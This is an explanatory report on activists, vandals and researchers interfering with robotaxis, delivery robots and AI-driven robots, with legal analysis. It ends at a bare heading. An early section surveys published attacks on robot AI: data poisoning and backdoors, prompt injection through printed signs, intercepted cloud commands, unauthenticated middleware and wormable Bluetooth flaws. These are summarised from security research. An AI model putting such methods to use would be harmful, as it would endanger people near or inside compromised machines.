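# Sabotage of AI systems by activists and the risks of tampering with deployed robots

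## How outsiders can interfere with robots and AI systems

Sabotage of a robot or an AI system is interference by someone with no authority over it, meant to make it fail or to stop people using it. Tampering is a broader term that covers any interference by such a person, whatever the motive. Targets include driverless taxis, delivery robots, the factories and data centres that support them, and programs that generate text or images. Some interference comes from activists, who act for a declared political or social cause, and some from researchers who look for flaws so that makers will fix them. Much of it has no stated cause.

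Tampering comes in four kinds:

- To obstruct a machine is to stop or block it without breaking it or changing its software. Children do this when they stand in front of a robot so that it cannot go on, an example from the Wikipedia article *Violence against robots*.
- To damage a machine is to break it, or to break equipment it depends on. Oravec (2023), in *Rage against robots*, retells the case of a Knightscope K5 security robot in Hayward, California, which a stranger knocked over one night in August 2019 and kicked repeatedly.
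- To alter a system is to change its software, model, training data or instructions without permission. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers on robots that run on large AI models, describe an experimental software package with hidden code: a robot that installs it leaks its security credentials, and an attacker can then send it false commands that pass as genuine.
- To infect a system is to alter it so that it goes on to alter others. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, which the same review covers, one compromised robot spread harmful plans to the rest of its team. A flaw that lets this happen between devices with no human help is "wormable", and researchers have found Bluetooth flaws of that sort in robots from the Chinese maker Unitree.

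People sabotaged machines long before robots existed. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, English textile workers with grievances about pay and working conditions, broke knitting frames and power looms in organised raids, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. Oravec (who dates the Luddites to 1815–1848, later than usual) treats such "machine wreckers" as forerunners of today's attackers, because many of them timed their raids for effect and spread word of what they had done. The comparison is weaker for hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot with a plastic bucket for a body, which two Canadian professors built to study how people would treat it. It crossed Canada in 2014 in the cars of willing strangers. In 2015, someone in Philadelphia tore it apart two weeks into a trip across the United States. Oravec rightly calls this only a "possible" case of anti-robot fervour, since she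 has no statement from whoever did it. The lack of known motives also weakens her larger proposal to treat some attacks on robots as hate crimes or hate incidents. Her evidence is largely press accounts from the United States and Britain, with no count of attacks (none seems to exist). She makes a stronger case that sabotage has changed since the Luddites, because an attacker can secretly reprogram the decisions of an autonomous machine, which was impossible with a loom.

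### One command, from tablet to wheels

An outsider's chances of interfering with a robot depend on which part of the system they target. For example, when a nurse uses a tablet to send a wheeled hospital robot to room 12 with a tray, the order passes through several parts before it reaches the wheels.

The nurse's tap goes first to the manufacturer's cloud servers, which hold the nurse's account, relay commands and send out software updates. An outsider can try to break into these servers from anywhere with a network connection, and one who succeeds can sometimes control the robot or see through its camera. For some robots, the servers also run the AI model that chooses the robot's actions. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI models in robotics are too large to run on the robot itself, so the robot sends its camera images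 away and receives its next action in reply. In the paper's example, someone who broke into that exchange could edit a warning sign out of the image before the model processed it.

The order travels from the servers across the internet, usually covering the last stretch by radio. An attacker must be nearby to interfere with Bluetooth, and either nearby or already on the hospital's network to interfere with Wi-Fi. Further back along the route, an attacker only needs access to a network the order passes through. Gong and colleagues describe a test by Shaikh and colleagues on a robot vacuum that got its plans from a language model in the cloud. An attacker between the vacuum and the model could delete the information about obstacles, or replace a safe reply with an unsafe motor command, without changing either the robot or the model.

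The robot's onboard computer receives the order. It runs firmware (the software installed on the robot) and middleware, which carries messages between the camera, the planner and the wheels. A person who gains root access, meaning full control of the operating system, can change nearly anything on the machine, but attackers often don't need that much access. DeMarinis and colleagues, also included in the review, found robots on the open internet whose middleware did not check who was connecting, so a stranger could list their sensors, read the data and publish control messages. Someone with physical access to a robot can also open it up, as Mayoral-Vilches (2025) does with an industrial robot arm in the doctoral thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*.

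A robot's sensors tell its computer where the robot is and what is in its way. They are the easiest part to reach because they must be exposed to their surroundings. According to *Violence against robots*, people in San Francisco in 2017 reportedly threw a tarpaulin over a Knightscope security robot, pushed it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. An attacker nearby can also interfere with sensors without touching them. Sato and colleagues, also cited in Gong's review, sent false signals to a car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and made it fail to detect objects at realistic high speeds. This attack is hard to place among the four kinds. It doesn't change the software, so it counts as obstruction if the car merely stops and as damage if the car hits a wall.

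The AI model combines the order with the sensor readings and chooses what to do. Outsiders can tamper with the model before the robot ships by planting material in its training data, which is called data poisoning. Sometimes they do this to leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Planting material on the web takes only an internet connection, but Gong and colleagues note that the successful attacks on robot models typically needed control over the training process, which few outsiders have. Once the robot is at work, an outsider may only need to be near it. Spoken words can push some models into unsafe actions, and a printed sign in front of the camera can serve as a prompt injection, which is text that an AI system mistakes for an instruction. Such signs work less well when the robot moves or the angle is poor, and many of the tests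 took place in simulation, so the published success rates are probably higher than attackers would achieve in practice.

The motors are the last part. An outsider can interfere with them directly only through physical contact, such as kicking the robot or jamming a stick in its wheels. Anyone who controls an earlier part also controls the motors indirectly, because motors carry out whatever commands they receive.

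If the robot gets stuck in a corridor, it may call a remote human operator. An attacker on the network can try to impersonate the robot or the operator. A cruder attack is to make more robots need help than the operators can handle. This happened by accident in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire blacked out much of the city and its traffic lights, and Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark junctions. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day. The remote staff could not keep up, and people had to clear about 60 cars from the roads by hand.

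### Why some faults reach a whole fleet

Breaking robots one at a time is slow. At ten minutes each, a thousand robots would take one person about 170 hours, and many people would see it happen. But if the robots form a fleet, meaning they are of one make and rely on the same software and servers, and they all accept the same credential, someone who steals it can interfere with all thousand with no more effort than one would take. The same is true of someone who gets a bad update onto the maker's servers.

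A shared fault can stop many vehicles at once, even without an attacker. More than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan in a single evening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). This was a sizeable part of Baidu's fleet of hundreds in the city. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, and nothing in the report suggests tampering.

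Shared software also makes repair cheaper. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service for a time and issued a software recall after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio. That car had exposed a fault common to many, and the company can copy a software fix to all of them, whereas a mechanic has to repair each bent axle individually.

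How far a failure spreads depends on how many machines rely on the thing that fails, whether that is software or a physical part. The San Francisco fire burned equipment at one site, and in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Jacobs describes clusters of cars idling at junctions in a region where Waymo had more than 800. A software flaw that an attacker can use only from a few metres away, with a different password for each robot, scales hardly better than physically attacking robots one at a time, unless a compromised robot can infect its neighbours.

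### The safe stop

Most robots have a safe stop, which halts the machine when something goes wrong that it cannot handle. For automated vehicles, the resulting state is called the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that a driver or automated system brings the vehicle to when a trip cannot continue, to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. The trip may have to end because of a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, or road or weather conditions the vehicle was not designed for.

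The minimal risk condition does not specify where a vehicle should stop, and a post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls it ambiguous. In the examples in *minimal risk condition*, an entry in Connected Automated Driving's European glossary, a motorway car with a minor sensor fault pulls onto the hard shoulder and switches on its hazard lights, while a slow town shuttle with a damaged lidar might stop where it is. The international standards body ISO (2024) classifies the possible manoeuvres, but its standard sets test procedures only for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

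The hospital robot can nearly always stop where it is without causing a problem beyond a late tray. It moves at walking pace and stays upright with the power off, and people can step around it.

Stopping may not make a car in traffic safe. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the minimal risk condition: that less motion means less risk, and that surrounding traffic will adapt to a slow or stationary vehicle. At 80 km/h a driver covers about 22 metres a second, which leaves little time to adapt to a car standing in a fast lane. In Wuhan some of the robotaxis stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out because other vehicles were passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) concludes that a manoeuvre made without any analysis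 of the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk", even if it ends well. Once the car has stopped, a remote operator may have to choose between leaving it in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk, according to *Automated vehicles* (2026). The delay can also affect people outside the car. GSMinfo reports that one robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes during the San Francisco blackout.

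A two-legged robot stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance, so if someone cuts the power it falls, possibly onto that person. Sinha and colleagues list avoiding falls among the traditional aims of physical safety for humanoids. To stop safely, the robot has to make a controlled movement, such as a crouch, which requires working sensors, software and motors. An attacker who has altered the robot may have disabled these.

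The safe stop also makes robots easy to obstruct. A robot that halts when a child steps in front of it will halt for anyone who does the same, and its maker cannot make it ignore deliberate obstruction without putting the child at risk.

### Who interferes, and what they disclose

People with quite different aims can commit the same act, and what they make public afterwards is often the best evidence of their aim. Activists want others to know their reasons, even if they hide their identities. The Luddites, for example, wrote to mill owners under the name of a mythical Ned Ludd to explain why they were breaking frames. Vandals declare no cause but may still publicize what they did. Oravec counts attacks staged for an online audience as a separate type, so a video of someone kicking a robot is poor evidence of activism.

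Criminals want money, data or access, and they generally do better by staying unnoticed, at least until they demand a ransom. Insiders, such as employees and contractors, are a borderline case because they have authority over part of the system but exceed it. Oravec quotes a researcher who had heard of British workers standing in the way of robots and committing "minor acts of sabotage". She adds that deliberate neglect of a robot is hard to detect until the harm is considerable, so an insider may cause harm this way without having anything to disclose or needing to hide.

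Security researchers look for flaws so they can report them, normally to the maker first and then to the public. Reports often carry a CVE number, the catalogue number of a known security flaw. A researcher who breaks into a stranger's robot without permission is tampering, but one who breaks into her own robot is not, since she has authority over it.

Researchers disagree about whether publishing security flaws makes robots safer. Mayoral-Vilches argues for finding flaws before attackers do, partly because robot makers take too little responsibility for security and leave it to users. He set out to build an AI that could hack robots better than any human, and he has released much of the work openly. Oravec worries that people who share successful exploits online will prompt more hacking. The effect of publication depends largely on how quickly the maker acts, because until a fix reaches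 the robots, a published flaw helps attackers at least as much as owners.

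## Traffic cones, eggs and fire against robotaxis

People were already attacking self-driving cars when most still had a human at the wheel. In Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) tested its minivans, police documented more than a dozen attacks and threats in 2017 and 2018, according to Phoenix New Times' *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too* (2019). Residents threw rocks, slashed tyres and swerved towards the cars. One man pulled a gun on a backup driver, and a court gave him a year of supervised probation. The newspaper describes the attackers as angry, upset or just bored. In the summer of 2023, robotaxis became a political target in San Francisco, where campaigners stopped the cars without breaking them.

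### Safe Street Rebel and the "Week of Cone"

Safe Street Rebel is an anonymous San Francisco group that opposes "car dominance" and favours walking, cycling and public transport. It was known for street theatre before it became interested in robots. Mission Local (2023) reports that in 2022 members blocked cars parked in the Valencia Street bike lanes with signs reading "So sorry, just a minute", like the notes some drivers leave on their windscreens. The group also marked easy-to-miss bus stops with about two dozen home-made signs.

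In early July 2023, Safe Street Rebel turned to the robotaxis run by Waymo and by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The California Public Utilities Commission was about to decide whether to let both companies charge fares across the whole city at any hour. The group announced a "Week of Cone", in which members placed traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis and invited everyone else to do the same.

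*Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) quotes a video in which the group complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles and added to traffic. In the accompanying post, the group called the cars "a surveillance nightmare". One organiser told the radio reporter Dara Kerr that residents had become "unwilling beta testers", and Kerr adds in *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones* that many members say they work in tech.

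City officials had also complained about robotaxis obstructing emergency vehicles. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, in which robotaxis ran over hoses, blocked fire engines or drove into active fire scenes. About a month later, KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* cited a police and fire department count of 55 incidents in six months. That is roughly nine a month, compared with fewer than five in Nicholson's count. The two counts may not cover the same things, but the difference fits her remark that the problems were becoming more frequent. There was less evidence about buses, with 12 reported incidents affecting the city's transit agency in about seven months, including a bus blocked in a narrow street.

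Accounts differ on why a cone stopped the car. According to Mission Local, the vehicles treat cones as a sign of an emergency. According to Kerr, a cone on the bonnet confuses the sensors. Neither company would explain it to her, and Waymo told Mission Local that the group's understanding of its cars was "incorrect" but gave no alternative. Both explanations could be partly right. A cone normally marks a place to avoid, but a cone on the bonnet moves with the car, so the car cannot steer around it. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who studied open-source driving software (not Cruise's or Waymo's), found that ordinary roadside objects could make it stop abruptly or swerve, partly because developers program it to be very cautious.

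Whatever the cause, the car flashed its lights and stayed where it was, a crude version of the minimal risk condition. It moved again only after somebody removed the cone. Members said company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

The group's rules were to leave cars alone if they were on bus routes, at bus stops, in the middle of a junction or carrying passengers, and members said they never took cones that were marking a hazard. Following these rules depended on what volunteers could see in the dark. On 8 July, four members accompanied by a Mission Local reporter tried to cone a Waymo with tinted windows and heard a woman inside swear at them. Afterwards they agreed to call "clear" before each attempt. The safeguards were weaker for the public invitation, because the video told viewers to check that the car was empty but nobody could make them do it.

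Coning did very little to keep robotaxis off the road. The four cyclists stopped three cars that night, and the group's best night that week came to about ten, possibly counting some cars twice. Waymo was then running about 100 cars at a time and Cruise 300 at night, so ten was about 2 or 3 per cent of the cars on the street. Cruise said that the cones had little impact on its fleet. The campaign did far better as publicity. One post drew 4.6 million views within days, and about 35 news outlets asked for interviews. An organiser told Kerr that the aim had been to create "a funny image that could captivate people", in which an ordinary traffic cone could disable a car built with billions of dollars.

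Waymo called coning "vandalism" and said it would report interference to the police. Cruise said coning risked causing congestion for local residents. The city's transit agency shared many of the group's complaints, but said it did not endorse anything that left more disabled cars in the street.

The commission postponed its vote from July to August, then voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers around the clock. Soon afterwards, a Cruise car with a passenger inside collided with a fire engine, and the state Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its fleet. In October 2023 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. The cones may have made officials more willing to act, but both restrictions on Cruise followed crashes.

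### Fires, slashed tyres and smashed windscreens

Some later attacks on robotaxis were much more destructive, and hardly any of the attackers gave a reason. In February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo, broke its windows and threw fireworks inside, and the car burned. Firefighters had reports of around ten people taking part, according to Fortune (2024), but no one is known to have explained the attack. A video shows other people cheering as someone hits the windows with a skateboard.

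That June, somebody slashed the tyres of 17 Waymos in three days. Some of the cars had riders inside. San Francisco prosecutors charged a 36-year-old woman, who pleaded not guilty. The San Francisco Standard's *Woman tire-slashed 17 robotaxis, prosecutors say. But Waymo was watching* (2024) reports that footage from the cars' cameras led to her arrest. Her public defender described her as "someone in need of help and not jail", and neither side suggested a political motive.

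The Los Angeles fires of June 2025 are harder to classify. People burned several Waymos during political protests, but the protests were against federal immigration raids. Whoever lit the fires may have objected to robotaxis, or may have just wanted to burn something. Without a statement from them, it would be a mistake to count the fires as a campaign against AI.

A traffic cone was also used in a San Francisco vandalism case that summer. According to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco*, prosecutors accused a 45-year-old man of diving onto the bonnet of one Waymo and putting a cone on its sensors, damaging two others and, in August, stamping in the windscreen of a fourth with a passenger inside. Safe Street Rebel also used cones, but the man declared no cause, and the alleged attack on an occupied car broke the group's rule about passengers.

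The attacks continued in 2026. In January a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and tried to lift it, shouting that he wanted to kill the three people inside for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, attributes this account to Doug Fulop, one of the passengers, and a police report supports it. In May two men smashed a Waymo's windows with a rider in the front seat. The Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* reports that in July Los Angeles police arrested a man who had climbed onto a Waymo in East Hollywood and was pulling pieces off its roof sensor. Only the January attack came with a stated reason, and although that man was clearly hostile to robots, shouting a grievance at strangers falls short of acting for a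 declared cause.

A burnt robotaxi isn't necessarily evidence of an attack, either. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* that an empty Waymo in San Francisco caught fire on 4 July 2026 after driving over a lit firework. Nobody appears to have aimed the firework at the car.

The order of events doesn't really support reading these incidents as an escalation from cones to arson. People in Arizona were slashing tyres and waving a gun roughly five years before the first cone, and nothing connects Safe Street Rebel to the fires. Press coverage sometimes encourages that reading, though. The Independent, for example, puts the coning and the Chinatown fire in one "spate of attacks".

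### Eggs in Denver

Waymo opened its driverless service in Denver in September 2026, and a man soon began trapping the cars and throwing eggs at them. According to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he would stop his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, then surround the Waymo with orange cones from his boot so it could not move. He then threw the eggs, sometimes from his seat, and drove off. According to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, he occasionally left the cones behind, so the car stayed stuck.

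A Waymo investigator told police that the company had recorded about 30 such incidents, all apparently by the same man. Waymo reported seven of them and asked for criminal charges. Previously, the company had seldom helped with prosecutions, according to Phoenix New Times. In 2018 it showed police in Chandler a video of a man harassing its cars but would not give them a copy.

Police had pictures of the Denver man, who has a beard and a brown ponytail, and they traced the Corolla to a company that leases cars to Lyft drivers. Jalopnik concludes from the lease that he was angry about losing fares to robotaxis, which is plausible but a guess. He has made no reported statement, and the lease doesn't show that he drives for Lyft. Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones* calls the eggings "coordinated protests", although he is one man with no declared cause.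 His motive is unknown, and he could as easily be a prankster as a protester. Ahwatukee Foothills News' *Waymo endures accidents and harassment in Chandler* (2021) mentions an earlier case in which an unidentified person threw eggs at several Waymos there.

Reports differ on the cost. The better-supported figure is about $2,000 for all the cleaning so far, which Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* attributes to Waymo's investigators. Head Topics gives $800 per incident, rising to $2,000 with labour and lost service. Both can't be right, since 30 incidents at $800 would come to $24,000, whereas $2,000 over 30 cars is about $67 each, a believable price for a thorough wash. The Head Topics figure deserves less weight because the page is an automated summary of a Daily Mail story.

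The amount matters because the prosecutors' first decision depended on whether there was damage. Philip Reinert, a deputy district attorney, found criminal charges inappropriate and called the affair a civil matter. Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the office, said, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Waymo replied that it had lost the use of the cars and had to pay for cleaning. Jason Dunn, a former US Attorney for Colorado, thought such losses probably met the test for criminal mischief.

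After the story spread in late November, the office reviewed the case again. Jablow said it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a way to stop the man. Officials were still investigating when Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* was published on 3 December 2026, and no one had been publicly identified or charged.

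### Who gets hurt when a robotaxi stops

The most obvious danger of a stopped car is that another car will hit it. CBS News' *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* describes an accident in August 2026 that involved no tampering. An empty Waymo stopped in a traffic lane where there was no sign, signal or marked crossing. The van behind it stopped in time, but a third vehicle hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Both drivers had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had slowed steadily to give way to a pedestrian waiting on the kerb, though the van driver saw nobody crossing. Police cited the driver of the third vehicle. A car that stops because of a cone presents the same hazard, and it is likely to stay there longer than one waiting for a pedestrian.

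Coning could also endanger people outside the car by delaying emergency services. A coned car in a narrow street could hold up an ambulance, as one robotaxi did during the San Francisco blackout, though neither KQED nor Taylor reports that coning ever caused such a delay. The incidents the fire department counted in 2023 were failures of the cars themselves, a point Safe Street Rebel emphasised. "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are," an organiser said. In the weeks after the commission's vote, a robotaxi sank into wet cement at a building site, and nearly a dozen others froze after a concert and blocked the streets.

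Later events have strengthened that reply. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had stopped in travel lanes and brought traffic "to a standstill". No protester has immobilised that many Waymos at once, at least in San Francisco.

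The reply answers only part of the objection to coning. It shows that robotaxis block streets on their own and that the protesters caused only a small share of the problem, but stopping another car could still have done harm. To argue that it didn't, the group has to rely on its rules.

The violent attacks most endanger the people inside the car. A taxi driver who sees a man hammering on the window will normally drive away, but a robotaxi's safe stop lets one attacker hold it in place with his body. Covering the sensors also keeps the car from moving. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*, Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, compares that to blindfolding a driver.

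The worst documented attack took place on 9 May 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, and reached the press in July. At about half past three in the morning, Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo at a red light in San Francisco's Marina District. A man in a hooded top walked up and held the front bumper, which kept the car from moving. He and a second man then took turns hitting the windscreen with stick-like objects. According to World Journal's Chinese-language report *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, Waymo's remote assistant noticed that the car had stopped moving and decided to call the police. Watson asked the support staff to move the car and told them, "They're going to kill me," but they refused because the men were blocking it.

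Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson couldn't sound the horn. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

Fulop and his companions had much the same experience in January. They rang the emergency number and Waymo's support line, which told them that Waymo would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby and that they would be all right with the doors locked. They were stuck for about six minutes, until bystanders began cheering the attacker on and he wandered far enough towards the group for the car to pull away.

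Waymo has a reason for its policy, since a remote order to drive past a person who is touching the car could kill that person, and staff watching through cameras may not be able to tell an attacker from a drunk or a bystander. Gazetteer SF cites the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who says that according to Waymo, its remote staff can give a stuck car simple prompts but cannot drive it in the ordinary sense. If a car needs a driver, the company sends one, which does not help a passenger during an attack.

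Some riders in this position felt no worse off than in an ordinary taxi. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded a car carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, an author. He was glad to be behind locked doors with cameras running, and thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Jeff Hunley, a passenger during one of the Denver eggings, was "more shocked than scared" and doubted that the man had noticed him. Riders' safety depends largely on whether the windows hold. Waymo calls such attacks rare, which is probably true given its 15 million trips in 2025, but the company's statements in these reports don't include a count. Fulop says he will avoid the service at night unless the policy changes.

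### Which laws apply

The law is clearest when someone damages the car. California's vandalism statute, section 594 of the Penal Code, covers defacing, damaging or destroying another person's property, and damage of $400 or more can make the offence a felony. For the 2025 case, *MAN CHARGED IN CONNECTION WITH MULTIPLE VANDALISM INCIDENTS OF WAYMO VEHICLES* (San Francisco District Attorney, 2025) lists three counts involving at least $400 in damage and one involving less, which earlier vandalism convictions made more serious. Burning a car also falls under the state's arson law, and both laws apply whether or not the vehicle has a driver.

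The vandalism statute is a poor fit for a cone that leaves no mark, although Waymo called coning vandalism in 2023. Members of Safe Street Rebel wore masks partly because they didn't know whether coning was legal, and the police had not answered Mission Local's question about its legality when the site published its article. The closest match is probably section 10852 of California's Vehicle Code, which forbids anyone to "injure or tamper with" a vehicle without the owner's consent and so doesn't require damage. A court would have to decide whether resting a cone on the bonnet amounts to tampering.

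Other laws assume a human is in the vehicle. Section 21701 of the same code prohibits interfering with a driver, or with the car's mechanism so as to affect "the driver's control", which is hard to apply when there is no driver. California also makes it an offence to maliciously obstruct the free movement of a person in the street. An empty robotaxi is not a person, but the law could apply to people stuck behind it.

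Denver's prosecutors have a similar choice. Criminal mischief in Colorado requires knowingly damaging someone else's property, and the state grades the offence by the amount of damage, so it matters whether the $2,000 bill is for one car or for 30. Two other Colorado offences, obstructing a street and second-degree criminal tampering, require no damage. The second covers tampering with another person's property to cause inconvenience or annoyance. Jablow's first statement therefore looks too sweeping. The lack of damage rules out criminal mischief, but trapping a taxi with cones seems to fit both of the other offences fairly well.

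Waymo can also sue, and in 2024 it brought civil claims against two people it accused of damaging its cars, including the woman charged with the tyre slashing. A civil claim needs less proof than a prosecution, and the damages can include lost income. To sue the man in Denver, Waymo would first have to learn his name, perhaps through a court order requiring the firm that leased him the Corolla to disclose it.

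When there is a rider in the car, the more serious offences are those against the person, such as threats, assault or false imprisonment, but police don't always treat the attack that way. According to Barmann, San Francisco police recorded the attack on Watson, who thought he was about to die, only as "malicious mischief", an offence against the car. Waymo refused to give Watson the video from its cameras, and police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged property, wanted to press charges. Watson therefore needed the company's cooperation to have the case pursued.

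Rules written for automated vehicles have mostly dealt with the companies' conduct. Assembly Bill 1777, a California law passed in 2024, has since July 2026 let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area. In his letter after the 4 July gridlock, Lurie asked the state to also require companies to prove that they can keep traffic moving at large events before they deploy there. He did not propose a new offence of obstructing a robotaxi, and prosecutions in San Francisco have so far relied on ordinary vandalism law.

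## Attacks on delivery robots

Delivery robots are wheeled boxes, about the size of a picnic cooler, that carry takeaway meals and groceries along the pavement. They have no passengers, so attacking one is usually less dangerous than attacking a robotaxi. It is also much easier, because one person can block a robot by standing in its way or knock it over with a kick.

Dan Ives, an investment-bank analyst, estimates that about 5,000 delivery robots work in the United States and expects 8,000 within three years, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Company figures make his estimate plausible. Serve Robotics (2026) says it deployed its 2,000th robot in December 2025. Its rival Starship Technologies has announced that it will end deliveries on American campuses and move its fleet of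 1,200 robots to cities, according to Jalopnik's *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*. Coco Robotics and Avride, which supplies Uber Eats in Philadelphia, also run fleets.

### What a robot can do about interference

Delivery robots use cameras and lidar to map their surroundings, and their software decides whether to cross, wait or find another route, as Jacobs explains in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*. Several companies also have staff who monitor the robots remotely and help any that get stuck. Spider's Web's Polish report *Roboty z jedzeniem ofiarami agresji* lists locked compartments and alarms among the other protections. Coco's operations manager says in Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) that the company's alarm "tends to deter tampering".

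These measures do little for a robot lying on its side, because it cannot stand up again and has to wait for an employee or a helpful stranger. In Los Angeles, Jag Gonzalez set a fallen robot back on its wheels and three hours later found a man kicking it. Some strangers also refuse to help. Spider's Web describes a passer-by in Washington State who would not press a pedestrian-crossing button for a robot, shouting that the machines take people's jobs. This held up the delivery but wasn't tampering, since nobody has a duty to assist a robot.

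Serve mostly tolerates attacks on its robots. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, told Semafor that the robots are "built to handle being kicked over", that cleaners remove graffiti at night, and that the company doesn't call the police or try to identify attackers unless a situation is dangerous. This probably saves money and avoids bad publicity, but it also keeps attacks out of police records. A Philadelphia police spokeswoman told the New York Times that her department learns of an attack only if someone reports it.

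### The attacks of 2026

Many of the reports describe people kicking robots or tipping them over. Uber Eats' robots had been in Philadelphia for 18 days when somebody kicked one over in the city centre, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (Chebanenko, 2026) adds that the pair responsible eventually stood it up again. In Miami, a man tried to throw a robot off a bridge.

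Other people defaced the robots, some with paint. Someone in Philadelphia wrote "destroy me plz" on the front of one, which kept operating. Wilkins reports in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* that a man in Los Angeles photographed a robot smeared with faeces.

Some attackers filmed themselves for an audience. Accounts linked to Sigil Kult, a collective of influencers in Los Angeles, posted clips of people beating a Coco robot. Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist who studies how people treat robots, thinks the hope of going viral encourages this. When she asked college students what it would take for them to kick a delivery robot, one in five said they would consider aggression for $100. People may not do what they say in a survey, but the answer suggests that some would attack a robot without any grievance. Eunisses Hernandez, a Los Angeles council member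 whose district has many of the robots, sees the vandalism as frustration with corporations and AI. That may be true of some attackers, though she is inferring it from the mood in her district.

### A video in Sacramento and an arrest in Philadelphia

In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it on the pavement. The video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", drew nearly 2.5 million views. The caption could be a sincere statement of activism, but it could just as easily be a joke written to attract viewers. The reports include no other statement from the men.

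Carolyn Marvin, a retired communications professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has stood in front of Uber Eats delivery robots whenever she had the time since the company introduced them in March 2026. On 14 October, aged 78, she stopped one on her way home from a flu jab. Police responded to a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot" and repeatedly told her to move. She refused, and they arrested her and cited her for disorderly conduct, according to Hunt (2026), in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*.

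Marvin says she is protesting against companies that replace delivery workers to increase their profits. She also objects to the robots' cameras and the danger to pedestrians, and she told CNN that people shouldn't "surrender the sidewalks to machines" (Hindustan Times, *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*). She estimates that she delays a robot by 10 to 15 minutes and says she never blocks people. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Marvin was planning to contest the charge under the First Amendment and continue her protest.

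The slogans in the two cases are similar. Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026) quotes a neighbour who remembers Marvin telling her that the robots were taking over the world. But Marvin obstructs the robots without damaging them, and her motive is clear because she acts under her own name and has specific complaints. The Sacramento men left only a five-word caption, which does not make their motive clear.

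Marvin learned only after her arrest that a Pennsylvania law, Act 106 of 2020, classes delivery robots as pedestrians. "I was under the impression that I had more rights than the robot did," she said. In one respect she does, because the robots must give way to human pedestrians, and operators who break the rules face fines of $25 to $1,000. Her citation is for staying after police told her to move, which the robots' duty to give way probably doesn't entitle her to do.

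### Why Starship left Sheffield

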